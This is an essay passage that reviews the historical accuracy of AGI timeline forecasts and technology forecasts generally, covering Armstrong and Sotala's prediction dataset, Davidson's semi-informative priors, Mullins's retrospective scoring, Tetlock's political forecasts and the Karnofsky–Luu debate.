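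The mathematician I. J. Good made several predictions about when advanced machine intelligence would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. After eleven years of research, his central estimate had moved from 20 years away to 24, though the two predictions were for somewhat different machines.

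### How many researchers shared the optimism

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. Some early researchers thought it would take only a couple of decades, partly because they believed that great chess drew on the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to mastering everything else. They were wrong. Chess programs eventually beat every human player but could do little else.

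But the best-known optimists expected human-level AI sooner than most of their colleagues did. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Linear interpolation puts the median date at about 2014, decades later than the dates Simon and Good gave. Even so, 59% of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2022 and were wrong.

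Public statements from the period were more optimistic than the survey. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares both with later forecasts. In a collection of public predictions, all six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. The larger survey does not show the same optimism.

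Some prominent researchers were openly sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky predicted in 1961 that an existing IBM computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live that long. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI methods in 1965, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus proved more reliable than the experts at Dartmouth, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this would have been hard to know in advance, because by any reasonable standard the experts should have been more reliable than an outsider.

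Most early AI papers gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, which would make the recorded predictions more optimistic than the field as a whole.

AI's second boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders and saved its owner about $40 million a year. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the same person. Up to the 1990s, the evidence mostly supports one episode of AI researchers promising human-level AI and failing to deliver it, rather than the repeated failures in the popular version of this history.

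### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave it a 50% probability, and the median answer for a group of experts. He did not adjust the dates of predictions that were only about partial AI or superintelligence. Some cases needed a judgement call, such as whether "within thirty years" is a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but this method could put their predictions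 50 years apart.

The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. If two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AGI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose a date. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, perhaps because they hope it will save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later tested whether older people predicted shorter waits, as the theory implies, and found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

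The other theory is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

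The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their dates, not whether they were experts. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", a mixture of predictions by experts who gave no reasons and by non-experts who relied on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

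Armstrong then grouped people by occupation and recalculated the figures. "AGI researchers" here means the small community of people who worked specifically on general AI at the time.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

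The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". Overall, predictions still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead. That 15-year window contains 36% of all predictions, but it would contain only about 16% if the 78% that fell within 75 years had been spread evenly over that time.

That preference doesn't make the predictions wrong. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 was predicting 2030 and may yet be right. The median predicted date in the original database was also 2030. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed when the paper appeared, and these could hardly have included any long-range ones, since a prediction made in 1960 that AI would take a century cannot fail before 2060.

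The database is also far from representative of opinion. AI Impacts cut it to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those came from three sources: a few of the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those from surveys. Dates from surveys tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to state them publicly.

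### Why expertise may not help

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still held that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines. His reasons were that they disagree widely, many of their predictions have failed, and psychological research on expertise suggests the task is unusually hard. The 2012 paper summarises that research as a list of conditions.

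| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | Conditions keep changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
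| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

AGI forecasting doesn't meet most of the conditions under which experts tend to make good judgments. Armstrong and Sotala find only one that it clearly meets, which is that people expect forecasters to make errors.

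Lack of feedback is the biggest obstacle to forecasting AGI. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and after a few years has learned from a thousand forecasts. Good had to wait until 1994 to test the central date he gave in 1970. AGI's arrival is also a one-time event, so forecasters won't be able to use the outcome to improve later forecasts of it.

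Forecasters can partly work around this by breaking the problem into smaller questions, predicting intermediate steps, or using an explicit model to calculate the date. In other fields, simple models often predict better than the experts who designed them. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how few AI forecasters had tried any of these methods. They add that a model based on steady effort is trustworthy only if building AI requires no new insight.

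The list is a reason to expect poor forecasts, but it can't show that AI researchers know nothing useful. Researchers who are bad at predicting the year might still be better than outsiders at judging whether AGI is more likely to take five years or fifty. With Grace's correction, the database doesn't settle whether they are.

### Whether missed deadlines count against new forecasts

Suppose ten forecasters each pick a different date for AGI: 1970, 1980 and so on up to 2060. By December 2026, the six predictions that can be checked have all failed, and the other four dates are still in the future. This would be true whether AGI were going to arrive in 2030 or 2300, so the failures can't help anyone decide between those dates.

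As long as AGI hasn't arrived, every past deadline for it must have failed, whatever the true arrival date. A list of 1,500 failed predictions is no more evidence about that date than a list of 15, because all the failures follow from the same fact, that AGI doesn't exist yet. Until AGI arrives, the only predictions that can be shown to be wrong are also those that were too early.

Missed deadlines are better evidence about the people who set them than about when AGI will arrive. Someone who was 95% sure of AGI by 1980 was badly overconfident, and their next forecast deserves less trust. If AI researchers as a group tend to be overconfident, a reader should widen the range around their forecasts to include both earlier and later dates, rather than just add twenty years.

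The reason a prediction failed also matters. The early optimists treated success at chess as a sign that general intelligence was close. A forecaster who treats success at mathematics the same way today could be repeating their mistake, but their failure doesn't refute forecasts based on different arguments. Some current forecasts also depart from the old pattern of dates. The expert panel's date of 2050 is 24 years away and fits the pattern well, but 2027 and 2028 are far too close to fit it.

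### What seventy years without AGI imply

Each year without AGI is some evidence that it is hard to build, because somebody would probably have built it by now if it were easy. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to measure how strong this evidence is. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists.

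The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and assume at the outset that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next year fails too. The probability that the next k years all fail is then

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

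because everything in between cancels. Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of AGI within k years = k/(n + k + 1)

After 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, the rule gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that AGI will arrive in the next ten years. The chance of AGI by 2097, another 71 years away, is 50%. In 1966, after ten years of failure, the same rule would have given 10/21, or 48%, for the following decade, about four times the current figure.

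Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, far more than even the Dartmouth organisers hoped for. Davidson argues that because the rule starts out much too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after decades of failure.

His solution is to choose a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his model the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and

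chance of AGI within k years = k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's preferred range for the first-year chance is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300. He bases this on rough comparisons, such as how long scientific fields have taken to reach other ambitious goals and how often mathematicians settle a well-known conjecture (about 1 in 170 each year). He considers all these arguments fairly weak.

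The answer also depends on when the waiting began. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols; 1945, for the first digital computer; and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Applying his formula to the ten years after 2026 gives:

| Waiting began in | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance 1/100 | First-year chance 1/300 |
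|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 1945 | 11% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule and much less under Davidson's best guess. Someone who always expected AGI to be hard isn't very surprised by seventy years of failure. If they started with a first-year chance of 1/300, those years only lower the yearly chance to 1/370. The failures alone therefore can't justify giving AGI a tiny chance now, and a forecaster who does so must have believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries.

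A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that there was never a clear "first trial" and that nobody can give it a sensible probability. The chance of AGI in 1956 is indeed hard to estimate, but in this model a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which people can at least argue about. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes success in the first year almost impossible. When both models had the same chance of success over the first century, their yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two after about fifty years.

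### Counting research instead of years

A year of AI research now involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1950s did. Davidson therefore also tries a version in which each 1% increase in the total research ever done counts as a trial.

He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with his figure of 4.3% for research in general. A year of growth at 4.3% counts as one trial, so a year at 11% counts as about two and a half. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as 159 trials, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 40/498, or 8%, instead of 4%. The extra trials before 2020 lower the chance, because they all failed, but the extra trials after 2020 raise it by more.

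He makes a similar calculation with the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to train an AI system. This has grown faster still, so the chance is higher again. His 2021 estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, waiting began in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
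| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these approaches, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. The range is wide mostly because of choices that nobody can check, such as the chance of success on the first trial.

Davidson's model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021, he thought this made its near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now probably makes them too low, because the model doesn't account for GPT-6 or the news about the Riemann hypothesis.

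This lets us estimate how strong a confident forecaster's evidence about current systems must be. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, little more than a year away. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72 for a single year, or odds of 1 to 71. To get from there to 65%, Legg would need evidence about 130 times as likely if minimal AGI is about to arrive as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's 1/370, he would need evidence nearly 700 times as likely. Both figures are somewhat too high, because minimal AGI is easier to achieve than what Davidson had in mind. Still, almost all of Legg's confidence has to come from what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving.

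## How often other technology forecasts came true

Researchers can count how often forecasts about technologies other than AI were right, because enough of the predicted dates have passed. These counts give base rates, which nobody can yet calculate for AGI forecasts.

Famous technology forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute suspected that fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, would spread widely in the 1980s and 1990s. They also thought it very likely that people would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes both predictions in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, and neither technology was in common use by the end of the century. According to Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and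 accuracy*, Ray Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2010, and later expected them to be everywhere by 2019. Steve Ballmer expected too little when, as head of Microsoft, he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

Individual examples can't show how often forecasts fail, because people choose them for how they turned out. Muehlhauser points out that people who think long-range forecasting is possible will list a few predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, while people who think it is impossible will list a few disasters, and both lists can be accurate. To calculate a rate, a researcher has to choose a set of forecasts without knowing the results and then check all of them.

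### The first counts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

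Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examines a list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). Albright counted the forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better as accurate, which was about 45% of them. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation.

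About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggests that Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict. That would help AI forecasters, because AI depends on the same chips. However, the 100 forecasts covered nine fields, an average of about eleven each, so the 80% figure is probably based on a small number of predictions. Some of those were also fairly safe, since many businesses already used computers in 1967.

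Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they meant only that each innovation had a good chance, but he rejects it because of a second list in the same book. That list contains "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list an even higher chance. If they had given each one 90%, their average Brier score would have been

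0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. In their defence, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine factors and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason wasn't clear from the data.

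The same study found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader's impressions from a large number of old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists were often right about what would become possible but expected it too soon, while respectable opinion nearly always underestimated what would become possible. If this pattern holds for AI, experts could be right that AGI is coming but still be of little help in predicting when.

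### How Mullins scored 423 forecasts

The most detailed count is in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Carie Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 study, did the count after Muehlhauser asked for a version that covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by organisations such as NASA and the United Nations. They covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

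Mullins's team found 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. It then removed twelve whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, which left 423. All twelve were failures, so removing them slightly raised the success rate.

A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 looked ten years ahead, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it. By this standard, 36% of the forecasts succeeded.

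To find out whether that is any good, Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed. The longest forecast looked 36 years ahead, and the largest error left in the data was 23 years, so Mullins assumed that every event was equally likely to happen in any of 36 + 23 = 59 years. A forecast that looks t years ahead has a window of 0.3t years on each side, plus the predicted year itself, which gives

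chance of success = (1 + 0.6t)/59

This comes to 7/59, or 12%, for a ten-year forecast and 19/59, or 32%, for a thirty-year one. The average over all forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years is 21%.

### Whether each method beat a guess

Mullins concluded that all the forecasting methods were more accurate than a random guess. This can't be right as it stands, because expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess.

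Mullins tested the methods in the wrong direction. The test for each method was whether its success rate was so low that a random guesser would rarely do as badly. If it wasn't, Mullins counted the method as better than guessing. But this test can only show that a method is worse than chance. A method exactly as good as guessing, or slightly worse, would nearly always pass.

To show that a method is better than chance, you have to calculate how often a random guesser would do at least as well. The last column of this table shows how often that would happen, based on Mullins's counts and the 21% rate.

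| Method | Successes | Success rate | How often a guesser would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 78 | 49% | Less than 0.1% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 36 | 42% | 0.4% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% | Less than 0.1% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% | 80% |

(The table leaves out two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

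Quantitative trend forecasts, which extend a measured quantity into the future, easily beat chance. Models and scenarios seem to beat it too. Expert opinion did not, with 10 successes compared with the 12 expected from guessing. A guesser would do at least as well as the experts four times out of five, but the shortfall could easily be bad luck, so it doesn't prove that the experts were worse than chance.

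Mullins also compared the methods directly. Quantitative trends did significantly better than expert opinion and scenarios, but their lead over models could be luck.

### Problems with the 21% rate

The 21% depends on the 59-year range, which nobody guessing in 1970 would have had a particular reason to choose. A 50-year range would give 24%, and a 100-year range would give 12%.

Mullins also averaged over forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years, although the study included only forecasts of ten years or more. Short forecasts have narrow windows that are hard to hit by chance, so including them makes random guessing look worse than it should. The next table shows the chance recalculated separately for each length, assuming that forecasts were spread evenly within each group.

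| Length of forecast | Number | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 31% |

Weighting these rates by the number of forecasts raises the overall chance of guessing right from 21% to about 25%. Trends and models still do clearly better than that. The evidence that scenarios beat guessing becomes much weaker, because a guesser would now do as well as they did about 7% of the time instead of 0.4%.

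The table also shows that longer forecasts did worse when compared with the correct chance rates, although Mullins found that forecasts of different lengths were equally accurate. Their success rates are almost the same, but a thirty-year forecast has a window of nine years on each side, which makes it easier to hit by chance than a ten-year forecast with a window of three. Ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those of more than twenty years did barely better than guessing. This agrees with Fye and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as forecasts get longer.

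The experts look even worse on this measure. About a quarter of their forecasts were for 36 years ahead, so they could be off by almost eleven years in either direction and still count as correct. By Mullins's formula, a random guess would have succeeded 38% of the time, but all of these forecasts failed.

### How much the comparison depends on a few documents

Some of the 423 forecasts share assumptions, but the calculations so far treat them all as separate tests. Forty of the trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on the growth of urban and rural populations. An error in the report's assumptions about birth rates would have made its forecasts wrong for many places at once. Forty forecasts that share an assumption provide much less evidence than forty unrelated ones, so the percentages in the table of methods overstate how sure anyone can be.

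All but one of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins's team could check also came from a single study, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. The poor result for "expert opinion" therefore mostly reflects the answers of one group of people, asked at one time about subjects as different as vaccines and weapons. The study also included a prediction of "high-IQ machines" by 2000.

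Some of those forecasts were hard to score. The study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The forecasters presumably meant something else, but it is now unclear what.

Much of the lead of quantitative trend forecasts also comes from one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, in which 19 of 28 forecasts came true. Those 19 are half of the method's successes. The other trend forecasts came true 19 times out of 50, or 38%, the same rate as forecasts made with models.

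Scenarios may have done badly partly because forecasters used them for harder questions. More than half of the economic forecasts used scenarios, and economic forecasts succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 41% for population forecasts. Muehlhauser argues more generally that it's very hard to know why some forecasts were accurate without a randomised experiment in which different groups use different methods on the same questions.

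### Whether forecasts are usually too early or too late

Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. If that were true of AGI forecasts, the habit of adding a few years to every predicted date would be a mistake.

However, this finding covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts for which Mullins had the date of the event. Most of the others had no date because the event had not happened or the team had not looked for one. A forecast of something that still hasn't happened was too early, perhaps by a very long time, but the average excludes it. Leaving out these forecasts makes the full set look less optimistic than it was.

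This effect is strongest for the experts. The events that did happen came, on average, about six years earlier than the experts had predicted, so they look pessimistic. But only 19 of their 58 forecasts had a known date for the event, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. Mullins's data therefore do not support the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen.

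### Why Muehlhauser learned little from old forecasts

Muehlhauser commissioned the study and chose its documents, but he doesn't think anyone should draw major conclusions from it. One reason is that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and many weren't.

In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. Mullins's team counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had first reached 55% in 1985, too early for the 30% window. The team also marked a forecast about NASA's antennas in 1985 as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

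Other forecasts said that something would not happen. One correctly stated that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. There is no date on which fusion power fails to arrive, so the 59-year calculation makes no sense for this forecast. For this reason, Muehlhauser doesn't find Mullins's random-guess rate convincing, and he has the same doubt about the rate in the 2013 study.

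Muehlhauser also looked at other collections of long-range forecasts and found problems that no scoring method can fix. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Many forecasters also had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

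Modern forecasters may do better because they know about these failures and can practise giving calibrated probabilities. Muehlhauser thinks this could make old results a poor guide to his organisation's forecasts. But he notes that its staff write their questions quickly and often imprecisely, which could make their forecasts less accurate than those in a careful study.

### Tetlock's political experts

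Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting avoids many of these problems because he wrote the questions in advance and asked for probabilities. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

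In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, had trouble doing better than people from other fields and better than base rates. They reject the common summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, because the book did not show that experts were no better than chance. The book also had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years.

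Tetlock has written that the accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Experts' predictions were not very accurate even on questions of one or two years, where they accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes. On longer questions, mostly of three to five years, they accounted for about 13%.

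The 2023 paper reports on forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and could finally score in 2022. The forecasts cover two subjects that change slowly: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which countries' borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance while avoiding questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

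The next table compares each group's average Brier score with the score for always giving the overall base rate. This baseline is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the base rate. The last column gives the skill score.

| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.25 |
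| Borders | Experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.24 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.28 |

Everyone beat the baseline, which counts against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is impossible. Experts on nuclear weapons did much better than other people, mainly because they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear. Experts on borders had no advantage. Accuracy declined with time on both subjects, but errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders.

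The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. There were only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they had to answer quickly. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

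The study suggests that expertise helps with long-range forecasts in some fields and not in others. Specialists in nuclear weapons could examine which countries had bomb programmes and which had given them up, but AGI forecasters have no earlier case to examine.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

In 2022, two writers looked at similar evidence and reached opposite conclusions about whether to trust long-range AI forecasts.

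In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded to people who dismiss such forecasts because they think past futurists did badly. He had asked Arb Research, a small research company, to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from entertaining stories and so wouldn't depend on having predicted the future correctly.

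Arb rated every prediction for accuracy and difficulty, and Karnofsky looked only at those made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right. Heinlein got about 35% right, including a prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, which were detailed and not at all obvious.

Karnofsky concludes that casual predictions by novelists were mediocre but not hopeless. People who forecast AI today put in far more work, weigh arguments on both sides and state probabilities, so he expects them to do better. He argues that even if they are only as accurate as Asimov, their forecasts are reason enough to take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world this century.

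Dan Luu, who writes about software and data, started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower scores. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10%. Kurzweil got 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu marked predictions as written, so he counted a prediction as wrong if it came true ten years late.

Luu thinks Karnofsky "rounds up". Karnofsky left out Arb's category for ambiguous results and near misses when calculating success rates, whereas Luu would count a near miss as a miss. Arb also marked as correct some statements that Luu wouldn't call predictions. One was only a claim that something "may well" happen, and another was a series of questions about computers in professional sport.

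Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on the scoring method. An admirer has put it at 86%. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Luu says Karnofsky took the result to be 12% true. That figure is the share of all individual ratings that were "true", although different volunteers had rated different predictions. When Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105, or 3%, counted as true.

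Luu's sample has weaknesses too. He chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, mostly predicted the next five to ten years in his own industry and got about half of his predictions right. Another, the economist Bryan Caplan, has won all 23 of his bets, but mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims, so his record is little evidence of how well he could predict a major change.

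Luu believes that the good forecasters succeeded because they understood their subjects in depth, while the futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. This fits Tetlock's findings about nuclear experts but not Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference. Luu also argues that stating probabilities doesn't help if the number the forecast mainly depends on is a guess, and he says the main AI forecast Karnofsky relies on has this problem.

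Neither of them has a baseline, so a 50% success rate could mean great skill or none, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He judges how difficult the predictions were by reading them, and admits that others might judge differently.

Part of the disagreement is about what a forecast is for. Karnofsky's generous scoring is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether advanced AI deserves attention at all, since a prediction that comes true ten years late was still useful for that. For timeline forecasts, Luu's stricter scoring is the better guide, because a forecast that is ten years off can't help someone decide between 2030 and 2040.

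### Which past forecasts resemble AGI forecasts

Someone who wants a base rate for AGI forecasts now has several to choose from.

| Set of past forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener on computing and communications | About 80% |
| Quantitative trends | 49% |
| Kahn and Wiener on all subjects | About 45% |
| Expert opinion, nearly all from one 1964 study | 17% |
| Well-known futurists, scored strictly by Luu | 3% to 10% |

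The rates also measure different things, because Mullins counted a forecast as correct only if its date was roughly right, while Albright's experts only judged whether a prediction for 2000 had come true.

Which past forecasts are the best comparison depends on the part of an AGI forecast being judged. A prediction of how much computing power companies will use to train AI in 2030 resembles the quantitative trend forecasts, because people have measured that quantity for years. It is also about computing, where past forecasters did best. A forecaster who works from such trends has some reason to expect a better record than the experts of 1964.

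But the forecaster must then decide what level of computing power, or what test result, is enough for AGI. Nobody has measured that threshold, so the decision depends on judgement about something that has never existed. In this respect it resembles the expert forecasts that did no better than chance.

People can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about what it leads to. Dixon roughly predicted how much cheaper telephone lines would become, but wrongly concluded from this that households would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread much faster than they did, which would have made the extra lines pointless. Wise found more generally that people are better at predicting technologies than at predicting their effects.

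Mullins's rule allows less error for shorter forecasts. A forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2050 would succeed if it arrived between about 2043 and 2057, but a forecast of 2028 would have to be right to within about seven months. Mullins didn't study any forecasts that short, so the 49% and the 17% don't apply to forecasts of AGI in the next few years. Shorter forecasts have generally been more accurate, but most of them were about ordinary events that happen at some point, whereas a forecast of a major breakthrough can be short just because the forecaster is bold.

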